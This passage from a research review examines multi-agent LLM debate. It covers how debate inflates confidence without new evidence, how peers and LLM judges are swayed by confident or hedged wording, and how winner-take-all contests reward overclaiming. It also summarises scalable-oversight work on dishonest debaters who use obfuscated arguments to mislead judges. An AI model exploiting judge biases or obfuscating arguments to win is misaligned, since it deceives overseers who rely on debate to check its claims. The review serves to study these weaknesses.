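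These debates can't show whether the more confident side was more often right, because a policy motion has no correct answer. They also can't reliably show whether the more confident side argued better. Prasad and Nguyen used AI judges to pick winners, but the judges disagreed with each other, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The agents were also betting on whether they would win with a side the experimenters had assigned, so an agent may become surer that it is arguing well without becoming surer that its side is right. Testing whether debate inflates confidence in answers requires questions with known answers and agents that are free to change their minds.

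### Why debate need not improve accuracy

*Debate or Vote* gives a simple mathematical model of that situation. Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each agent keeps a count for each answer, which is larger the more the agent believes in it. To respond, the agent draws a set of $K$ probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one) whose parameters are its counts, then draws an answer according to those probabilities. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness in a language model's output. Averaged over both draws, the probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total count, so an agent whose count for the right answer is $a$ out of a total of $A$ gives it with probability $p=a/A$.

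After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every response it has seen that gives that answer, including its own. If it has seen $n$ responses and $c$ of them are right, its belief in the right answer becomes

$$p'=\frac{a+c}{A+n}$$

If all the agents have the same belief $p$, each response is right with probability $p$, so $c$ averages $np$. Since $a=pA$, the new belief averages

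$$E[p']=\frac{pA+np}{A+n}=p$$

The expected belief in the right answer is therefore the same after the round as before it, which makes this belief a martingale. The proof requires that the agents whose responses an agent sees have, on average, the same belief as that agent. This holds for copies of one model that all read one another, because they start with the same counts and make the same additions.

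For example, suppose five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If four answer correctly, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 7/10, and if two do, it falls to 5/10. On average three answer correctly, which leaves the belief at 6/10.

Debate can make the final vote slightly worse. In this example, a majority of the five initial answers is right 68.3% of the time, but after one round of debate this falls to 66.7%. Voting on the initial answers helps because they are drawn independently. The answers after debate are no longer independent, because all five agents have reacted to the same chance pattern of initial answers.

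Agents in the model react only to how many responses gave each answer, not to the quality of the arguments. Belief in the right answer will tend to rise if real agents can tell a sound argument from an unsound one, and to fall if wrong arguments are more persuasive.

### How beliefs can harden without new evidence

The same model has a consequence for confidence. This is an inference from the update rule, not a measurement of real agents. Each round adds $n$ to the total count, whatever the responses were. In the example, the total starts at 5 and reaches 30 after five rounds. Suppose belief in the right answer is still 60%. At the start, one additional wrong answer would have lowered it to 3/6, or 50%. After five rounds, it would lower it only to 18/31, or 58%. The standard deviation of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures the agent's uncertainty about the probability, is

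$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{A+1}}$$

and falls from 20 percentage points to 9. The belief has become more precise, although no agent has looked anything up or received any new information about the question.

An agent would be right to become more confident if each response reflected separate evidence, as in Condorcet's theorem. Here, the responses are random draws from a belief the agents already shared, so an agent that counts them is counting the same evidence again.

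This can make calibrated agents overconfident. Suppose the five agents answer many questions with two options. Each agent always starts with three counts for one option and two for the other, and the option with three is right 60% of the time. If all five give that option, their belief in it rises to 80%, but it is still right 60% of the time, because their responses depended only on the belief they started with. Averaged over all possible outcomes of one round, the agents' confidence in the option they favour rises from 60% to 62%, while the accuracy of that option falls from 60% to 56%. After two rounds, confidence is 64% and accuracy is 55%. Accuracy falls because the agents sometimes switch by chance to the less likely option.

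### Debate compared with a vote

In the experiments in *Debate or Vote*, five agents ran either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two texts was more helpful and harmless. The table shows average accuracy when every agent read all the others:

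| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote beat two rounds of debate only because of the arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, debate scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.5 points lower with debate than with the vote, even without the arithmetic problems.

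After three rounds of debate, Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic score fell to 67%, well below a single agent's 81%. The Dirichlet model does not predict so large a loss, so these agents seem to have given up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On the two benchmarks that the researchers repeated with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, debate in which every agent read all the others' responses scored within a point of the vote.

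Other results suggest that neutral influence is common but not universal. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate to classify how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case changed 249 predictions for the better and 236 for the worse. When the initial prediction had been most certain, 62% of the changes were for the worse. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate brought little gain over a vote for Qwen2.5-3B, as the Dirichlet model predicts, but a lasting gain for the newer Qwen3-4B under the same protocol.

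### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of trying again. They used teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral-3-8B. The agents answered alone in the first round and revised their answers in two more. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers, stated confidences and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

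The questions came from GSM-Hard, which is school mathematics with unusually large numbers, and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table gives the average confidence and accuracy of individual agents after the third round. The last three columns show how many points higher confidence was for right answers than for wrong ones:

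| Model and benchmark | Debate: confidence / accuracy | Self-correction: confidence / accuracy | Difference, debate | Difference, self-correction | Difference, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 97.9% / 56.1% | 97.7% / 54.0% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 98.1% / 14.4% | 97.9% / 37.3% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 89.3% / 36.9% | 88.1% / 32.2% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
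| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 95.1% / 59.9% | 93.5% / 62.2% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 98.9% / 59.0% | 98.2% / 63.5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 84.7% / 43.8% | 85.9% / 42.4% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The most extreme case is Ministral on GSM-Hard, with 98.1% confidence and 14.4% accuracy. Ministral was just as confident under self-correction, but debate lowered its accuracy. Agents that held the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. Compared with self-correction, debate widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in three of the six cases and narrowed it in the other three. Confidence had little room to rise, since more than three quarters of each model's first-round confidence scores were already 100.

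The loss of discrimination is more consistent: in all six cases, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after debate than after self-correction. With a difference of half a point on a 100-point scale, a maximum-confidence rule would have almost no basis for choosing between right and wrong answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the loss to agents conforming to their peers. But the unrelated text also reduced the difference in every case, often by as much, so some of the loss may come from reading any additional text.

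Debate also makes agreement less informative. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents gave the most common answer after debate, but the team's vote was right only 60.7% of the time. After self-correction, 81.7% gave the most common answer and the vote was right 66.7% of the time. A system that reported the vote share as its confidence would have been overconfident by 29 percentage points after debate and by 15 after self-correction.

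Using a larger model did not by itself remove the problem. In a smaller test on GSM-Hard, 96.5% of agents running the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agreed after debate, and the vote was right 58.6% of the time. With self-correction, agreement was lower, at 79.3%, but accuracy was higher, at 63.0%.

Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, did better. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised its team's accuracy from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction. On GSM-Hard, however, debate lowered accuracy from 73% to 72%. Its agents also ended up almost unanimous on both benchmarks. Each of these scores comes from only 100 questions. The models in these tests and in the policy debates all date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the frontier models of 2026.

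### Confidence over a longer discussion

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tracked confidence in a wider range of discussions. Groups of three, five or seven agents worked on medical, financial, ethical and other questions, usually for up to five rounds, and saw one another's confidence from the second round on. The agents ran open-weight models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Confidence rose about twice as much in discussions that ended with a wrong answer. The first-round figures below follow by subtraction:

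| Final answer | Confidence in first round | Confidence in final round | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6% | 93.1% | 5.5 points |
| Wrong | 78.9% | 89.3% | 10.5 points |

Part of this difference arises because confidence can't exceed 100%. The discussions that ended wrong started with lower confidence and so had further to rise, and both groups covered roughly half of the remaining distance. Whatever the cause, confidence became less useful for telling right outcomes from wrong ones. It started 8.7 points higher in the discussions that would end right, but by the end that lead had shrunk to 3.8 points.

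Some of the rise in confidence may have been justified, because discussion corrected more errors than it introduced. On six of the eight datasets, the first majority answer was wrong and the final answer right in 21% of discussions, while the reverse happened in 4%. In some set-ups the agents could also get new evidence during the discussion by searching documents or using a calculator, and the Dirichlet model doesn't allow for this. Neither point justifies the rise in confidence in discussions that ended with a wrong answer.

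When the agents agreed in the first round, their answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 46% when they needed more rounds. A group that is still debating after the first round therefore has reason to be less confident, but the agents' confidence tended to rise as they continued.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found, unlike some other studies, that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after debate, with AUROC rising from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. Confidence was still a poor guide. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers with 60% to 70% confidence. Agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether the answer was right.

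Judges' confidence may remain more useful than debaters' confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that judgments made after a debate were right 61.3% of the time in one set of cases. Among the most confident 27.6% of those judgments, 75.0% were right.

### Populations that converge on false claims

In the Dirichlet model, belief moves up or down by chance, with no overall tendency in either direction. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found such a tendency in real models, testing eight of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Dhayalkar gave each model a conversation in which it appeared to have already stated the probability that a claim was true. The model then read a message with another agent's probability for the same claim and gave a new one. Dhayalkar repeated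 this for 45 true, false and unsettled claims, with seven starting probabilities each for the model and the other agent, and four wordings of the message.

In 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, the new probability fell outside the range between the two old ones, which could not happen if agents simply averaged. When two copies of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exchanged views, they moved towards agreeing with claims whether or not they were true. Their average belief rose by 23 percentage points for true claims and 25 points for false ones. Llama 3.1 8B did much better, with average belief rising by 19 points for true claims and falling by 9 points for false ones.

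Small drifts can add up over repeated exchanges. Dhayalkar ran groups of twelve agents for eight rounds and averaged how strongly they believed two false claims at the end. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ended at 73%, Gemma 3 4B agents at 79% and Llama agents at 14%. Changing the model moved the result by up to 82 points, while changing which agents could talk to one another moved a model's result by at most 11.

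Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Populations based on the two smallest Qwen models reliably came to believe the false claims. Those based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 did so in 83% and 88% of runs. Populations based on the other four models rejected the false claims. For the two smallest models, populations that began at 30% belief ended in almost the same place as those that began at 70%.

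Each model's average drift doesn't by itself explain the result. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in false claims fell by an average of 2.5 points across all the single exchanges, but it still rose in the model's populations. The agents exchanged only probabilities in fixed wording, so none could correct the others with a good argument, as one might in an ordinary debate. Dhayalkar warns that the findings may not carry over to frontier models.

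The wording of the messages also mattered. With everything else unchanged, simulated populations of Qwen2.5-3B ended with an average belief of 30% when the messages were assertive and 61% when they were hedged.

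## Do agents and judges favour claims that sound confident?

The wording of messages changed what Dhayalkar's simulated populations came to believe. Tone could also affect which peer an agent follows or which answer a judge chooses.

Favouring the confident answer can be sensible. Suppose two agents disagree about a question with two options, and one answers plainly while the other hedges. If plain answers are right 80% of the time, hedged answers are right 60% of the time and the agents err independently, then the plain answer is right in 73% of such disagreements. Preferring the plain answer gains nothing if hedged answers are right just as often. To find out whether listeners respond to tone itself, an experimenter has to change the tone without changing the answer.

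### Judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with five judge models. The researchers took the 20 expressions of certainty and 20 expressions of doubt that language models use most often, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added them to existing answers, and people checked that the edited answers read naturally and that it was still clear which ones were right.

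In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and marked the candidate right or wrong. Tone should not have mattered, because the judge had the correct answer. But GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's right answers when they were plain and only 73.7% when they were hedged. It also rejected 88.6% of the wrong answers when they were hedged and 82.1% when they were plain. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain right answers and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and accepted hedged answers slightly more often, whether they were right or wrong.

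In the other task, the judge had no reference answer and chose between a right answer and a wrong one. The table shows how often it chose the right one. "Emphatic" answers contain an expression of certainty:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 90.4% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.3% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
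| Emphatic | Plain | 70.4% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Emphatic | 63.4% | 75.8% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 58.0% | 72.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

Every judge was less likely to choose a right answer when it was hedged or emphatic than when it was stated plainly. An agent would therefore do best with these judges by leaving out its doubts without insisting on its certainty.

A judge's bias against hedging can outweigh a difference in answer quality. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from two GPT models, it chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers.

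Tone barely affected human judges. Nine people marked 100 answers against reference answers, with three people seeing each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on both the plain and the emphatic versions, and 87.0% on the hedged version. However, reference answers make tone easy to ignore, so it might affect people more when they judge without them.

### Newer judges

Judges from 2025 are harder to sway. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 351 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A language model toned down the preferred answer and made the other more assertive, with words such as "undoubtedly". This reversed 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 10.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some small models trained specifically as judges did worst, with 68.4% reversed for Prometheus-7B.

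Two features of the test make the low rates hard to interpret. The measure counts verdicts that judges change by chance, which raises the rates. Across the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. But Zhou and colleagues also kept only pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer after the rewriting, which probably lowered the rates by removing some of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge.

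The judge's instructions also affect how much it favours assertive answers. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability that the judge would favour it by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt, at most 2 points under the most robust prompt, and 8 to 14 points under the least robust. Models can also rate people lower for hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models evaluating job interviews gave confident answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61.

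The most recent comparison of judges tested cues related to hedging, but not hedging itself. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They subtracted the verdicts that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice, and counted a bias only if a cue clearly changed at least five more verdicts in 100. By this standard, claiming that most people preferred the worse answer did not bias any of the 2026 judges. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone still did, though the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear.

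Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less to run than language models. Claiming that a majority favoured an option biased five of them. Beyond what chance would explain, the claim changed 6 in 100 verdicts by the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 by two decision models built on it. Switching to a cheaper judge may therefore bring back a bias that newer language models have mostly lost.

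### Which agents do their peers follow?

An agent in a debate also acts as a judge, since it decides how far to adopt its peers' answers. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) studied which agents have the most influence. In each group, five copies of one model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two sizes of Qwen2.5, discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The copies often had different assigned roles, such as doctor or careless student.

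They described each discussion with a model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Agent $i$ starts with a belief $s_i$, a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and its belief in the next round is

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j}w_{ij}b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the agent's stubbornness (how strongly it holds on to its first belief), $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives its current belief, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives peer $j$. Bause and colleagues fitted these values to the discussions, then calculated each agent's influence, which they defined as how much its first belief contributed to the group's final belief.

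Agents with more concentrated initial beliefs had more influence, especially if they were more confident than the next most confident agent. Competence, measured as the probability an agent initially gave to the right answer, also predicted influence. These factors and others, such as agreement with the group, together explained about 70% of the variation in influence. A classifier predicted with 90% accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential in its group, although always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time in groups of five.

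An agent can have influence in this sense without persuading anyone. If two agents differ only in stubbornness, with $\gamma$ at 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, and $\alpha$ at zero for both, solving the equation for their final beliefs gives the stubborn agent 86% of the influence and the other 14%. This is because the stubborn agent hardly moves while the other moves towards it. Bause and colleagues found that confident agents were more stubborn and that stubborn agents had the most influence. The confident agents may therefore have gained influence because their peers responded to their confidence, or only because they changed their own beliefs less.

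Bause and colleagues did not vary confidence independently of correctness either. The confident agents tended to be the competent ones, so following them was often justified. An agent's role also affected its influence, which suggests that influence depends partly on the impression an agent makes.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to give way when its opponent's argument came with higher confidence. Here too, the researchers could not tell whether the confident arguments were better or whether the models were responding to the confidence score. Debate still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

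How reliable confidence has to be depends on the measure of success. Suppose each of five agents is an expert on a different fifth of the questions. The expert assigns the right option a probability of 90%, while the other four agents assign 25% to each of the four options. According to a formula from Bause and colleagues, using confidence to pick one agent gives a better Brier score than averaging all five if it picks the expert at least a third of the time. But the average always ranks the right option first, with 38% against 21% for each of the others, whereas picking the expert only a third of the time would give the right answer on about half of the questions.

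### Peers that agree, and peers with titles

Controlled experiments avoid the problem that confident agents tend to be competent by scripting the peers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had a model answer a question, showed it short statements from six invented peers, and asked it again. The statements gave an answer but no reasons. They used 2,500 questions and four models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

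| Peers' answers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three each giving a different wrong answer | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All six right | – | 51.5% |
| All six giving the same wrong answer | 62.9% | – |

Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected by only 19. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed group, the right answer already leads each wrong one by two votes. Making all six peers right adds four votes to that lead, while making them all wrong cuts it by eight, leaving a six-vote deficit. The questions that a model first got wrong are probably harder, too. Models followed unanimous wrong peers 63% of the time and unanimous right peers 51% of the time, a much smaller gap.

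The models also differed widely. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers, while Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4%. But Gemma also resisted correct peers, fixing only 5.0% of its wrong answers when all six were right.

Qu and colleagues came closer to testing confidence by varying how many peers committed to an answer, while the rest said they were unsure. The committed peers were evenly divided between right and wrong. Models changed their answers in 25.3% of cases when no peer committed and in 34.9% when all six did. The rate rose from 7% to 31% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 44% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B.

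The 25.3% figure also shows that models often change their answers even when their peers offer no answers, perhaps just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) is designed to separate the effect of being asked again from the influence of peers. It compares agents that reconsider alone, agents that also see their peers' answers, and agents that see both the answers and the reasoning behind them.

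Authority labels had a smaller effect than agreement. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in the mixed group a title such as "team leader", the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 20.6%. In another test, one to five titled peers supported one answer and the other peers supported a different one. Increasing the titled peers from one to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points when it was wrong. But each added titled peer also added a vote for that answer, so this increase combines the effects of authority and the number of peers supporting the answer.

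Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated status from reliability. A model read a peer's argument along with a description of the peer as either a professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds of the model choosing the peer's answer over its own, calculated from their average effects:

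| Model | Strong instead of poor track record | Professor instead of member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 |

All three models gave more weight to track record than to status, and deferred less to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. Deferring to a good record is reasonable if the record is real, but here the record was only a phrase in the prompt, which the models could not check. A system would therefore have to supply the records itself instead of letting agents describe their own.

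Batra and colleagues also separated a peer's answer from its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, a disagreeing peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of adopting that answer by 1.8, while the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by 3.7. The peers in Qu and colleagues' study gave no reasons, so real peers may have more influence than those did. The larger effect of reasoning doesn't show that the models weigh it carefully. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading its peers' responses, it had already settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning of its own 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone.

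### Longer and more persuasive arguments

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how peers argue. One agent made the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers, some of whom had been told to argue for a wrong answer.

With one such peer, lengthening the peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs generally made the deciding agent less accurate. On questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The larger Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the question's text contained enough information to answer it, but by almost nothing when it didn't.

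Ko and colleagues then had three misleading peers appeal to their own expertise, to logic or to emotion. These styles did not make Qwen2.5-7B less accurate than neutral arguments from the same number of peers. Appeals to expertise and logic did lower Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on difficult academic questions, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on the stereotype questions that lacked enough information.

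Of these tests, the appeal to expertise comes closest to testing a confident tone. But the manipulated peers always argued for a wrong answer, so the tests can't show whether the same techniques would help right answers equally. If so, the techniques would favour whichever side used them, whether it was right or wrong. Longer arguments also contain more content, so their effect may not be due to style.

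### Judging two opposed debaters

A judge that hears both sides may be harder to mislead, because each debater can attack the other's claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make this case in *AI safety via debate*, arguing that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. A debater with a false answer has to support it with further claims, and its opponent only has to point out one that fails. The judge can then check that claim without settling the whole question.

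This requires the honest debater to find the flaw and the judge to recognise it. Barnes (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, describes how this can fail when a dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't locate it. The judge then sees one debater with a detailed case and another that can only insist the case is wrong.

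In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. They did not make one debater sound surer than the other, so their results don't show how well a judge would resist a confident debater facing a hesitant one.

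Kenton and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that the benefit also depends on the judge.

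Opposing persuaders can also cancel each other out without making the listener more accurate. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents in simulated social networks for ten rounds, using four models from OpenAI and Google. A single persuader generally moved the agents towards its position on a policy. When two persuaders took opposite sides, the agents' average beliefs ended much closer to the model's beliefs without any discussion. Policy questions have no correct answer, and the researchers did not vary the persuaders' confidence. If a judge of factual questions returned to its own view in the same way, debate would protect it from a confident liar but leave it no more accurate than it would be alone.

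## Do contests, auctions and betting markets favour overconfident agents?

An agent loses nothing by sounding sure when a judge or a peer reads its answer, but in contests, auctions and betting markets it can gain or lose by its claim. The rules therefore determine whether overconfidence is rewarded. Theoretical results conflict. In one evolutionary model, overconfident competitors take over the population, while in a standard model of repeated betting, they lose their money.

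### Claiming a contested prize

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals that can each claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses $c$, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each individual claims when it believes it is the stronger. It misjudges its rival's strength by $\varepsilon$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and overrates its own strength by $k$. An unbiased individual has a $k$ of zero, and an underconfident one has a negative $k$. Inheritance or imitation spreads the values of $k$ that earn the most through the population.

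When $r/c$ is above 3/2, the only stable outcome is a population in which everyone overrates itself by $\varepsilon$. To see where the threshold comes from, take such a population and compare an individual with $k=\varepsilon$ to one with $k=-\varepsilon$. They act differently only when the two sides look fairly evenly matched. In half of these cases, the individual is really the stronger but has overrated its rival. The rival then claims only half the time, so claiming earns $r-c/2$ on average. In the other half, the individual is really the weaker but has underrated its rival. The rival always claims, so claiming costs $c$. Adding one case of each kind gives

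$$\left(r-\frac{c}{2}\right)-c=r-\frac{3c}{2}$$

which is positive when $r/c$ is above 3/2.

When $r/c$ is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population is also possible if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. In Johnson and Fowler's simulations with normally distributed errors, overconfidence took over whenever $r/c$ was above about 0.7, even though a fight could harm each side more than the resource would benefit it. When fighting harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold fell to 0.45.

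In this model, overconfident individuals gain by claiming resources that stronger but more cautious rivals leave alone, and by not giving up resources they would have won. Nobody bluffs, because rivals cannot see $k$.

If agents compete for a task, $r$ corresponds to the reward for getting it and $c$ to the penalty for a failed claim. A maximum-confidence rule sets $c$ to zero, the value that most favours overclaiming. The rule also gives the task to the agent that claims more, whereas in the model the stronger side wins a fight, so the model may understate how much the rule rewards overclaiming. However, the model describes populations in which successful traits spread, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of language models unless someone copies or retrains the winners.

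### Contests with a single prize

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports, but not if only the agent with the best score is rewarded. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%.

If the first forecaster reports 80%, it wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it reports 95%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0225 but quadruples its chance of the prize. The second forecaster then has the same reason to go above 95%. If the organisers break ties at random, both end up reporting 100%, and each has an even chance of winning. A forecaster that lowered its report alone would win only if the event didn't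 happen, which the first thinks is 20% likely and the second 10%.

Contestants do behave strategically. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data science platform Kaggle, modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive to maximise the chance of a top finish in Metaculus forecasting tournaments that pay only the top few places.

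Such contests reward forecasts that differ from the others, and extreme confidence is only one way to differ. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must guess a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The honest answer is 0.5, and if all three give it, each wins a third of the time. If one forecaster guesses slightly below 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.5, that forecaster wins almost half the time.

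Exaggerated forecasts can still be useful when combined. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are strategic than when they are honest. Exaggeration is more clearly harmful when a system uses the contest to choose one agent and then accepts that agent's reported probability without adjusting it.

Ranking agents by average score causes a different problem if they can choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is below one half, should skip every question whose true probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$. For example, a forecaster with a score of 0.09 should expect to worsen its average by answering any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if it knows that probability exactly. An agent that answers only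 questions with nearly certain outcomes can therefore rank above a better forecaster that answers every question.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks its winner without any randomness. Their alternative is a lottery in which better forecasts get better odds. With $n$ forecasters, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

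$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

where $R_i$ is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. The forecaster can affect only its own score, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected score, which means reporting its true belief. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if it is honest and 49.4% if it reports 95%.

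By these numbers, the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. To pick the best one more reliably, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows, but it can take many events. If one of two agents has an average score 0.02 better than the other's, it wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 events for a 95% chance of winning the prize. An AI company could test agents on that many questions with known answers, but the organisers of a contest about world events could not find enough events.

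The guarantee for repeated lotteries also requires that forecasters treat the events as independent. If the events always have the same outcome as each other, adding more of them gives no new information about which forecaster is best, and no contest can solve that problem.

### Repeated betting

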